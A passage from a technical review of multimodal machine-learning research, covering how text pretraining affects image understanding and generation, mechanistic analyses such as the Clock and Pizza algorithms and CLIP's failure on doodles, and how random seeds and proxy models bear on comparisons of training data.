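The steady rise disappears, but text still looks useful. The model with 90% text had a ninth as much training in understanding images as the model with 10% text, yet it scored 3.1 points higher. All of these models later had the same training on visual questions, which probably made up for some of the missing image training.

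The three papers agree that text can improve visual answers, but they change different things.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, mixtures | Kind of text | Amount of text and later visual training |
| Tong and colleagues, main comparison | Whether pretraining included visual data | Amount of text |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, added text | Amount of web text | Amount of visual data |

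Neither of the 2026 papers compares reasoning text with visual description, so neither tests Han and colleagues' central claim. The best match is with an earlier experiment in which Han and colleagues gave models between 0 and 100 billion tokens of web text before visual training, and scores generally rose with more text. But in that experiment, OCR and chart scores depended much more on model size than on the amount of text, whereas in the 2026 experiment they rose sharply as text was added. The 2026 experiment included an extra benchmark on reading documents, and its models learned text and images together, so the difference could have several causes.

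The agreement is also less independent than it looks. The papers share several researchers, and all three projects used the Cambrian collection of visual questions for training and very similar benchmarks for testing. A weakness in the collection or the benchmarks could affect all three.

### An asymmetry between understanding and generating images

*Beyond Language Modeling* and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also study image generation as a separate ability. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong and colleagues combined different amounts of text and image data, up to 100 billion tokens of each. More text consistently improved image generation, while more images hardly changed how well the model predicted text. They suggest that text helps because the model has to understand the prompt. But in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, text also improved generation without a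 prompt, so understanding prompts better can't be the whole reason.

The same paper reports that training on image understanding improved generation, but that training on generation left understanding roughly unchanged. To examine this more closely, the paper uses artificial scenes of simple objects and removes one concept at a time, such as "yellow" or "four or more objects", from the understanding data, the generation data, both or neither. These conditions fill all four cells of the design described at the start of this section.

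Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding images and generating them. A model trained to answer questions about yellow objects, but never to generate them, was no better at generating them than a model with no training on the concept. For spatial relations, size and number, learning to understand images did help the model generate them. Learning to generate images had close to zero effect on understanding, apart from a slight benefit for counting. The small effects are uncertain because the researchers used only 100 test items per concept and relied on another model to judge the generated images.

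They then gave the models 2,000 steps of training that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already generated the concept learned to answer questions about it much faster. Their accuracy, averaged over this training, was 0.13 to 0.27 higher than that of models new to the concept. The earlier training had evidently helped in a way that the first test didn't detect. Text pretraining could do the same, so it makes sense to test language models after some visual training, as Han and colleagues did.

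### Text that contains no visual knowledge

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* combined natural images with text in which every "word" was a single letter repeated a few times. This text lowered the error in image generation by more than real web text did. The usual explanation for the benefits of training on text is that text describes the world, and that a model can use the descriptions when it processes images. That can't explain this result, because the repeated letters contain no information about objects, space or logic.

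Something about learning even a trivial language task made the model better at generating images. Processing more tokens doesn't seem to be the reason on its own, because when the model processed the second kind of data but did not learn from it, the results were about the same as when that data was left out.

Web text may still teach the model more about the visual world than trivial text does, but it is much harder to learn, so it may also take up more of the capacity the model needs for images. Trivial text improved image generation when text and images had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually, but made it worse when text and images shared all the weights. The researchers measured this effect only for generation, so trivial text might not help the model answer questions about images.

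Non-visual data can also help a model that only processes images. According to *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), vision transformers did better on image tasks if they first trained on procedurally generated data that contained no images. The average gain over the usual starting weights was 3.4 percentage points. Code and mathematics might help Han and colleagues' models in a similar way, by preparing the network to handle structured input in general. Replacing the code with sequences generated by simple rules would test this. If these sequences helped as much on visual questions, the benefit of code would have little to do with visual knowledge or reasoning.

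### Whether the order of training matters

A training stage's apparent contribution may also depend on when the stage occurs. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models first on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then on equal amounts of text and visual data, for a total of one trillion tokens. The longer the models trained on text alone, the worse they did on most visual tests. But lengthening the text phase also reduced the visual data from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion, which could explain much of the decline.

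A later comparison removed this confounder. The researchers trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, with equal amounts of visual data. One model's training included images from the start, and the other's included them only after 60% of the run. Their average visual scores were 41.4% and 40.7%, so the effect of timing alone was small, at least in this pair of runs.

The researchers also trained models on text, image understanding and image generation one after another, in all six possible orders. No order matched joint training on the visual tests, even when the model revisited some earlier data. Revisiting the data improved the scores slightly, so forgetting probably accounts for part of the gap. The contribution of text in Han and colleagues' models is therefore specific to models that learn text first and images afterwards. Researchers can still ask what text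 contributed to a model that learns both together, but they can't attribute that contribution to a separate text stage.

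## From a difference in behaviour to a mechanism

Training on code and mathematics can make a model better at answering visual questions, and training on repeated letters can make one better at generating images. Neither result identifies the mechanism, meaning the internal features and computations behind the improvement. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, even in a network that only adds numbers.

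### Two ways to add on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so on a clock face 10 + 3 = 1. This is called modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks learned from the same data and reached 100% accuracy on the sums used for validation, yet they used different algorithms.

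The two algorithms the researchers describe most fully both place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 3 is at 90° and 10 is at 300°. To add 3 and 10, the Clock algorithm adds their angles to get 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 on the clock.

The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies on a line through the centre of the clock at an angle of 15°, half of 30°. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 1, such as 12 and 1 or 5 and 8, lie on the same line, and every other answer has its own line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza, and the network finds the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

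This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close enough to cause errors. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

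The weakness also shows in how strongly a network favours the right answer. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ depends on the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum, so the two networks give the same answers. But the Pizza score is also lower when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. For each circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

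Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on its design. Networks with ordinary attention, which can weigh inputs differently from case to case, tended to use Clock, while those with nearly fixed attention tended to use Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the others used procedures that Zhong and colleagues didn't work out in detail. Knowing the training data and the accuracy therefore wasn't enough to identify the algorithm, even for simple sums.

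A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same, more abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, for example every fourth number, and several groups together single out one answer. This is a little like identifying a number from its remainders after division by several others. Clock and Pizza can still count as different mechanisms, since networks may follow the same outline with different operations. A claim that two models share a mechanism therefore has to include the level of description.

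### Equal scores on one test

No test of the answers could tell a perfect Clock network from a perfect Pizza network. In most practical tasks, though, models that do equally well on the standard test differ on other tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models.

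They illustrate this with an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and $D$ the number of days they are infectious. Infections initially grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate this difference from early case numbers, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But each infected person initially infects $R = \beta D$ others, which is 3 in one case and 1.4 in the other. In this simple model the largest share of the population infected at once is

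$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R},$$

or about 30% for the first disease and under 5% for the second. A model fitted to the early data could predict either.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

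The 50 networks must have differed internally in ways that ordinary photographs didn't reveal. Similarly, a training-data experiment may show no difference between two datasets on one test even though the resulting models rely on different cues. More varied tests would catch some of these cases and take much less compute than retraining. But once a test reveals a difference, researchers still need evidence from inside the models to find out what produces it.

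### Why CLIP fails on doodles

Kempf and colleagues turned to measuring CLIP's internals when it failed badly on doodles from DomainNet's quickdraw collection. They had trained it on photographs, all the other styles, and doodles of 330 classes, but no doodles of the 15 test classes. The model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from the 330 classes but only 1.7% from the other 15. Adding doodles of those 15 classes to the training data raised accuracy on them to 51.5%, so they weren't too crude to recognise.

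The researchers first suspected the captions that mentioned the style, such as "a doodle of a lion". Doodles look so different from other pictures that CLIP might have had trouble giving a doodled lion a vector similar to those of other lions. It could still reduce its loss by putting all doodle vectors in a separate region, near those of captions containing "doodle". The doodle vectors did form a separate group, which fits this idea. If this separation stopped CLIP from using what it had learned about lions in other styles, captions that didn't mention style should help.

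The researchers retrained the model without any captions that named a style. In plots, the doodle vectors were better aligned with those of other styles than before, but accuracy was only 0.7% on the 15 new classes and fell to 46.2% on the familiar ones.

This counts against the hypothesis that the captions cause separate vectors, which in turn cause poor accuracy. The change had its intended effect inside the model, which supports the first link, but accuracy didn't improve, so the experiment doesn't support the second. Guessing would score about 0.3%, so there was no sign of even partial recovery.

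The captions could still be one of several obstacles, each enough to cause the failure on its own. The plots show how the styles mix, but classification depends more on whether each doodle is close to the right class name. An accuracy of 0.7% means that nearly all the doodled lions, penguins and other new classes were closer to a wrong name than to the right one.

Another possible cause is the shortcut suspected with sketches, which here would mean that CLIP assigns every doodle to a class whose doodles it saw in training. A model trained on the other styles but no doodles scored 4.8% on the same 15 classes, so adding doodles of the 330 classes seems to have lowered the score. For classifiers trained on labels, the drop was larger, from 10.1% to 0.7%. But the scores were low even without doodles in training, so this shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

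### Measuring shared features and circuits

Kempf and colleagues then proposed that CLIP processes doodles through a largely separate circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Such a circuit could work for classes with doodles in the training data, but it would fail on a doodle of a lion, because CLIP had learned about lions only from other styles. They tested this with several measures of how much different styles share inside the model.

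One of these measures uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features. Given an image vector $a$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_f\,a), \qquad \hat a = W_g\,z,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W_f$ and $W_g$ to reduce

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when $\hat a$ closely reproduces $a$. The second term, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature values, pushes most of those values to zero. Kempf and colleagues used 4,096 features for vectors with 1,024 entries. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as fur or a curved outline.

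For each class, they listed the most important features in each of two styles and calculated the overlap between the lists. If photographed lions and clipart lions share four of their top ten features, the overlap is 40%. They averaged this over lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 features. Training on the other styles as well raised the overlap by 7.1 points for clipart and 4.1 points for sketches, compared with training on the natural-only set.

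On a list of ten features, 7.1 points is less than one extra shared feature. The researchers also used models based on CC12M, whose "natural-only" images include many sketches and clipart pictures, because the autoencoder found poor features in the models from the main experiment. Adding images of the 330 classes in the test style as well gave slightly smaller increases in overlap, 6.9 and 3.4 points, but slightly higher accuracy. Overlap and accuracy therefore didn't rise together at every step, though these differences are too small to conclude much from.

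To examine the layers before the final vector, Kempf and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two styles arrange the same classes. At a given layer, let $X$ contain the average activations for each class in one style, and $Y$ the same for another style. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then show how similar each class is to every other class. In photographs, for example, lions may be close to cats and far from pizzas. CKA measures whether the other style has the same pattern:

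$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

HSIC measures how closely two such tables vary together after centring. Doodles had the lowest similarity to other styles, especially for the 15 new classes. A high CKA score would not have shown that two styles use the same features, because rotating all the vectors for one style preserves the relations between its classes and so leaves the score unchanged.

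The circuit analysis asked which neurons matter for each class in each style. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in the model's score for a class when the neuron's activation is replaced, here by zero:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \text{score with the neuron at zero} - \text{normal score}.$$

Switching off every neuron separately would take too long, so Kempf and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in activation. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer, and for each one they found the three earlier neurons that affected it most. This gave them one network of neurons and connections for doodled lions, another for photographed lions, and so on.

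They compared these circuits in two ways. Neuron overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Doodles shared the fewest neurons with other styles.

The other comparison, the Weisfeiler–Lehman graph score, also takes connections into account. It starts with a label for each neuron, then repeatedly replaces each label with one that encodes the neuron's old label and those of its neighbours. After three rounds, two neurons have the same label only if their surroundings match too. The score counts matching labels across all the rounds and scales the result so that identical circuits get 1. Doodles scored 0.218, and the other styles averaged 0.268.

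| Style | 330 classes | 15 test classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clipart | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Paintings | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Infographs | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Doodles | 0.218 | 0.211 |

### Does generalisation require shared circuits?

Kempf and colleagues conclude that sharing enough intermediate features and circuitry is crucial for generalisation. The measurements fit this explanation well. The low score for doodles of the 330 familiar classes doesn't contradict it, because a separate circuit should work for classes the model has seen as doodles.

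But all the circuit scores come from the model whose test style was doodles. That model had trained on all 345 classes in every other style, so it never had to generalise to new combinations of class and style in clipart, sketches or paintings. The comparison is therefore between one style where generalisation failed and five where it wasn't needed. A better comparison would use the models that had to classify clipart or sketches of classes they hadn't seen in that style, and did so fairly well. If sharing is crucial, those styles should still have high scores in those models.

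The low scores could also come from the images themselves. Doodles consist of a few lines, while photographs have textures, shading and backgrounds. Even a model that recognised every doodled lion might process doodles and photographs with different neurons. In that case, the low similarity wouldn't explain the failure.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute because there is no threshold for how much sharing is enough, so any success could be attributed to sufficient sharing and any failure to too little. Kempf and colleagues estimated the effect of changing individual neurons, which is good evidence that those neurons matter to the model's scores. But they did not change the amount of sharing and observe the effect on generalisation.

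One could do this by controlling which images pass through which layers. Suppose an image encoder has two copies of its middle layers, but all images use the same early and late layers. Clipart would be a good test style, because CLIP does generalise to new clipart classes to some extent. Researchers could train three versions on the same images and captions:

- **Shared:** all images pass through one copy.
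- **Separated by style:** clipart passes through one copy and all other images through the other.
- **Separated at random:** the same number of images pass through each copy as in the previous version, but regardless of style.

As in the original experiment, the training data would contain clipart of only 330 classes. If separation by style lowered accuracy on the 15 new classes much more than random separation did, without a similar drop on familiar clipart, that would be strong evidence that sharing the middle layers matters. Random separation serves as a control because splitting the images also gives each copy less training data. If accuracy on the new classes stayed about as high, generalisation would not require shared weights in those layers. The researchers should still compare the computations in the two copies, since separate weights might learn the same ones.

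For doodles, the opposite test would be to increase sharing by adding a loss term that rewards similar middle-layer activations for doodles and photographs of the same class, using only the 330 familiar classes. If the circuits became as similar as those for clipart but accuracy on new doodles stayed near 1%, more sharing would not be enough to raise accuracy. If accuracy rose, a control that matched doodles with photographs of the wrong class could show whether the correct pairing was responsible. Both experiments need several seeds, because changes to the design or loss can affect training in other ways.

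### Caption detail and the gap between images and text

In the doodle experiments, changing the captions changed CLIP's vectors without improving its answers. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the connection between captions and vectors more systematically. CLIP tends to place images and captions in separate regions of their shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. Schrodi and colleagues suspected that captions cause the gap by leaving out most of what is in an image.

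They tested this with pictures of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. Every caption named the digit, but they varied how many of the other properties the captions mentioned, keeping the images the same. As the captions mentioned more properties, the gap narrowed and accuracy rose. When the captions mentioned every property, training closed the gap even if it was large at the start. This makes it unlikely that the gap comes mainly from the random starting positions of the two encoders, which earlier work had proposed as the cause.

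They found the same relation between captions and the gap on real images. They trained CLIP on CC12M with full captions, half of each caption or a quarter of it, and the gap was larger when the captions were shorter. They changed the captions directly in both experiments, so the results are good evidence that caption content affects the gap.

Their proposed mechanism concerns uncertainty. When a caption is only "a 1", many images fit it equally well, so the model should be less confident about which one belongs to it. CLIP can lower its confidence by raising the temperature or by reducing the similarity between images and their captions. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.2 to another. At a temperature of 0.1, CLIP gives the right caption a probability of 99.8%. Raising the temperature to 0.6 reduces this to 73%. Keeping the temperature at 0.1 and lowering the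 similarity to the right caption from 0.8 to 0.3 gives the same probability, but moves the image and its caption apart.

To test whether CLIP uses the second route, Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, once with a temperature that could change and once with a fixed temperature. The model with the fixed temperature reached a similar level of uncertainty but developed a larger gap. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers blocked one route and saw more change along the other. They do not claim that the gap itself changes the uncertainty, and note that it may only be a measurable sign of other changes in the vectors.

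Changing the gap after training gave a less clear result. A few entries in the vectors accounted for most of the gap, and setting them to zero gradually closed it. Retrieval accuracy dropped sharply, then partly recovered as more entries were set to zero. Those entries also affect which images and captions are closest to one another, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the gap is useful.

The same project examined CLIP's tendency to represent objects more strongly than their properties. In the captions of LAION-2B, words for properties are more frequent overall than words for objects, so word frequency can't explain this bias. The researchers trained five models on the digit images. For each model, a different factor, such as colour or thickness, appeared in every caption, and the model came to favour that factor. However, existing CLIP-like models with a smaller object bias weren't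 clearly better at recognising properties. The experiments show how captions can produce the bias, but give little reason to think that the bias explains failures at recognising properties.

### More colours and parallel vectors

In a different setting, del Río, Florea and colleagues (*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, 2025) looked for a mechanism behind compositional generalisation. They trained a model on artificial scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders with accompanying descriptions, and it had to fill in missing words, such as an object's shape. In training, cubes and cylinders appeared in only some of the colours.

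With eight colours, the model did well on familiar combinations but got almost every shape wrong on new ones, even though guessing among three shapes would have been right a third of the time. The model had most likely learned to infer shape from colour. If green objects were often cylinders in training but never cubes, it would label a green cube a cylinder. This pattern of errors is good evidence of which cue the model used, but not of how the network processed it.

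Raising the number of colours from eight to 216 improved accuracy on new combinations by as much as 89 points. Adding more images with the original eight colours slightly reduced accuracy, and a quarter of the data with 216 colours worked much better than the full set with eight. Limiting each image to three colours also improved accuracy on shape by up to 14.8 points, but made the model worse at naming colours.

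Del Río and colleagues connect these results to the normalised mutual information between properties and to parallelism in the model's vectors. Mutual information is low when an object's colour does little to predict its shape. Parallelism means that the change from a red cube to a red cylinder points in the same direction as the change from a blue cube to a blue cylinder, which is close to the additive structure that Uselis and colleagues studied. Training on datasets with lower mutual information led to better generalisation and greater parallelism.

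They manipulated the data and observed the parallelism, but they only inferred that it helps produce correct answers. Breaking the link between colour and shape could improve generalisation and make vectors more parallel without one causing the other. To test this, researchers could keep the eight-colour data and add a loss term that encourages parallel vectors for the familiar combinations. If accuracy on new combinations improved, that would be stronger evidence that parallelism is a cause.

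### How words become connected to what they describe

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying the components behind an ability. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of children's conversations that included notes about what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models had to learn that "book" in the notes was connected to "book" in speech.

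In the test, a note mentioned either a book or some other object, and the model predicted the last word of a sentence such as "I love this…". For a word $v$ and a context $c$, they measured

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\ v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c,\ u_{\text{scene}})}\right],$$

where $u$ is another object. If "book" has a probability of 20% after a note about a book and 5% after a note about a toy, the value for that comparison is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. The average became positive during training, and the frequency with which the words occurred together couldn't fully explain the effect.

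The connection was concentrated in the networks' middle layers. Certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried information from the scene's "book" to the position where the model predicted the next word. Similar patterns appeared when image features replaced the written notes. The effect also appeared in Mamba-2, a network that processes sequences without standard attention, but not in an LSTM, an older type of network. Comparing types of network can't isolate one component, but Wu and colleagues removed one confounder by matching the four-layer LSTM with a four-layer Mamba-2 that also lacked shortcut connections between layers.

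Wu and colleagues also report causal interventions on the models' internals, which go further than observing where information appears. But changing the scene in a test doesn't show which training data produces these attention heads. To find out, researchers could shuffle the pairing of scenes and speech in the training data, as Vong and colleagues did with video frames and utterances. If the heads no longer formed, correct pairing would be necessary for this kind of network to develop them.

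### Swapping activations between images

The clearest manipulation of a mechanism in a larger multimodal model is in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which studied how five existing models keep track of where objects are. In one test, the researchers showed a model three coloured squares and asked it to name the colour of a square in a given position relative to another.

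The researchers ran the model on two images with different colours and different questions, then copied the activations at the last word of the second question into the run on the first image. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the correct answer is "red". In the second image, the correct answer is "black", the colour of the square on the right. After the copy, the model should answer "blue" for the first image if the activations contain only the position, and "black" if they contain the colour itself.

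In one of the models, copying activations from layers 0 to 19 had no effect. Copying from layers 20 to 22 made the model answer "blue", and copying from later layers made it answer "black". The model evidently worked out the object's position first and then used it to find the colour. A linear probe couldn't have shown that the model used the position information.

Further analysis traced most of the position information to the image encoder, and the language model played a smaller role. The information was also present in parts of the image vectors corresponding to the background. When Cui and colleagues amplified it in natural photographs, up to 55% of the wrong answers became correct. This is strong evidence that the information affects the models' answers about realistic images as well as in simple tests.

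The training data of the five models differed in many uncontrolled ways, so the experiment can't show which data produced the mechanism. The table compares these studies with the analysis of doodles.

| Study | Change to training data | Internal property | Evidence for its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | Styles, classes and captions | Shared features and circuits | Sharing observed, role inferred |
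| Schrodi and colleagues | Detail in captions | Modality gap | Gap manipulated, role unresolved |
| Del Río and colleagues | Number and distribution of colours | Parallel vectors | Parallelism observed, role inferred |
| Wu and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Attention heads that carry scene information | Internals manipulated |
| Cui and colleagues | None | Position information | Information manipulated |

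A single experiment could combine the two kinds of manipulation. Researchers could train two image encoders on the same pictures, one with captions that mention left and right and one with those words removed, then connect each to the same language model and give both the same further training. If the second version made more mistakes about position, they could amplify its position information as Cui and colleagues did. If accuracy recovered more than it did after amplifying unrelated information by the same amount, that would be good evidence that the captions had affected the answers through the position information.

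## Chance, model size and prediction from many training runs

Two image encoders trained on the same captions will get different scores if their random seeds differ. A new seed changes the first weight updates, later updates build on those changes, and the finished model gets a slightly different set of questions right. When two encoders are trained on different captions, the difference in their scores needs explaining only if it is larger than the differences that seeds produce.

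### How large a difference chance can produce

In an invented example, researchers train CLIP three times on photographs and three times on photographs plus sketches of cats, then test all six models on dog sketches. The models trained without the cat sketches score 39.3, 39.8 and 40.3%, and those trained with them score 40.0, 40.5 and 41.0%. The averages differ by 0.7 points, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.5 points.

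With $n$ runs per condition, average scores $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_0$, and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$(\bar m_1-\bar m_0) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_0^2}{n}}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for three runs per condition, well above the 1.96 that applies to very large samples, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The margin is $2.78 \times \sqrt{0.5/3}$, or about 1.1 points, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.8. The cat sketches may have had no effect or helped by almost 2 points. With nine runs per condition and the same standard deviation, the margin would shrink to 0.5, and a difference of 0.7 would be hard to attribute to chance.

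One run per condition gives no estimate of the margin. Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve this, because the models start from the same weights but their data, and therefore their updates, differ from the first batches onwards.

In practice, three seeds can leave much about a comparison uncertain. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP with every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders. For most image encoders, the average score over 30 zero-shot tasks rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. They then used three seeds to repeat the comparison that had shown the smallest fall, and found an average fall of 0.81 points, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.40.

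They report $p = 0.04$ from a one-sided test, which counts only falls as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.9. The better evidence is that scores fell for most of the image encoders and with both datasets.

### Measured variation between seeds

Seeds matter least when every run starts from the same trained model. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's CLIP was trained further on infrared images with three seeds, average recall had a standard deviation of only 0.02 points. Kempf and colleagues trained models from scratch on sketches, clipart and paintings, and found spreads of 0.1 to 2.0 points, even though they averaged each result over three consecutive passes through the data as well as three seeds.

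How much results vary between runs also depends on the test. *KALE* (2026), which is about aligning CLIP's image features with DINOv2's, reports seven runs that differed only in how far the learning rate (the size of each update) could fall. The standard deviation was 0.10 for retrieval and 0.41 for zero-shot classification, but 4.3 and 5.3 for two linear-probe tasks. A gain of 4 points would therefore be convincing on the first two tests but unremarkable on the linear probes. Similarly, the results of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers varied more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

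The training data can change how much seeds matter. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) compares multimodal language models trained on two datasets, MAmmoTH-VL and one the researchers curated themselves. On grounding (locating what a phrase describes), the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 18.3% with a standard deviation of 14.2 when trained on MAmmoTH-VL, and 75.4% with a standard deviation of 1.7 when trained on the curated data. Some runs on MAmmoTH-VL evidently learned much more about the task than others, so their average is not a good description of any of them.

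Measuring how much results vary between training runs helps to separate real side effects from noise. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) reports three runs of a method for training a 2-billion-parameter multimodal model to check whether descriptions match images. For three runs compared with one fixed starting model, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 times the standard deviation. The average gain on tests of composition was 3.51 points, with a margin of about 0.7, so the improvement is clear. The model also lost 0.39 points on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, but the margin there is about 1.2, so the loss could easily be chance.

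A standard deviation from "three seeds" can also leave out some of the randomness. The seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) changed the initial weights but not the order of the data, so the reported variation is probably too low. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran the same trained model three times, which measures only how repeatable the test is. Neither design measures the variation from the choice of questions. A model that gets 30% of 1,000 questions right has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points from that choice alone. The margin for a difference between two models is usually smaller if both answer the same questions. Similarly, more seeds wouldn't show how Kempf and colleagues' results would change with 15 other test classes.

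*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) fine-tuned five image–text models ten times each, using different random seeds. The standard deviation of a model's scores averaged only 0.3 points, but its best and worst scores often differed by a point or more. That gap is about what one would expect, since ten random results typically span around three standard deviations. Someone who trained each model only once could easily choose the wrong one as the best.

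### What one seed can show about thirty mixtures

Han and colleagues used a single seed and kept the order of the visual training data fixed, to get stable results. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. This uncertainty matters most for their 30 mixtures of reasoning text and visual description, whose average visual scores ranged from 30.7 to 32.7%.

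That range is weak evidence by itself. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, 30 runs on identical data would also span about 2 points on average. The pattern of the scores is more informative. This table gives 24 of the scores, in percent, with the share of reasoning text across the top.

| Visual description | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
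| 5% | 30.7 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| 10% | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| 15% | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.8 |

Models trained with 15% visual description beat those with 5% at all eight shares of reasoning text, by 0.8 points on average. If visual description made no difference and the chance errors were independent, the same percentage would score higher in all eight comparisons only once in 128 times. The other six mixtures suggest that the benefit doesn't continue past 15%. With 60% or 65% reasoning text, scores fell at each step as visual description rose from 15% to 30%.

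The table also allows a rough estimate of the noise, if we assume that each share of reasoning text and each share of visual description adds a fixed number of points. The scores scatter around this pattern with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two single runs would have to differ by about 0.6 points before the difference was convincing. Twelve other mixtures are within 0.6 points of the best one, and their shares of reasoning text range from 55% to 80%.

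The grid supports the claim that a broad region of mixtures is good, but not that 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description is the best mixture. Averaged over the three rows, the scores for 60%, 65% and 70% reasoning text are almost the same. The highest of 30 scores is likely to come from a lucky run, so a repeat of the winning mixture would probably score a little lower. The noise may also be larger than 0.2, because the shared seed could have favoured a group of similar mixtures.

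Han and colleagues then tested 11 more practical mixtures, raising the share of reasoning text from 33% to 61%. The visual score rose from 32.4% to 33.4% with two small dips, which again makes a trend believable. They chose the seventh mixture as the best balance between language and vision. The ninth had the same language scores and was 0.1 points behind on vision, so training with another seed might well have changed the choice.

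### Whether small text models predict larger ones

Even when random seeds can't explain a difference between models trained on different datasets, the difference may be specific to one model size. Companies and researchers often assume it will hold at other sizes. They train a small proxy model on each candidate dataset, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. Most careful tests of this practice are on text-only models.

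*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compares the losses of small language models with those of 760-million-parameter models, using ten training datasets that include Wikipedia and several filtered collections. The losses of 57-million-parameter models, trained with 1/175 of the computing, generally correlated strongly with those of the large models. With 1/370 of the computing, the correlation was weak on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions and answers.

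Some small models predicted the large ones well even though their own answers were no better than guesses. This is possible because training data can change a model's loss without changing its answers. If a dataset raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 20% while a wrong option stays at 40%, the loss improves but the answer remains wrong. A zero effect on a small model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the data would have no effect on a large model.

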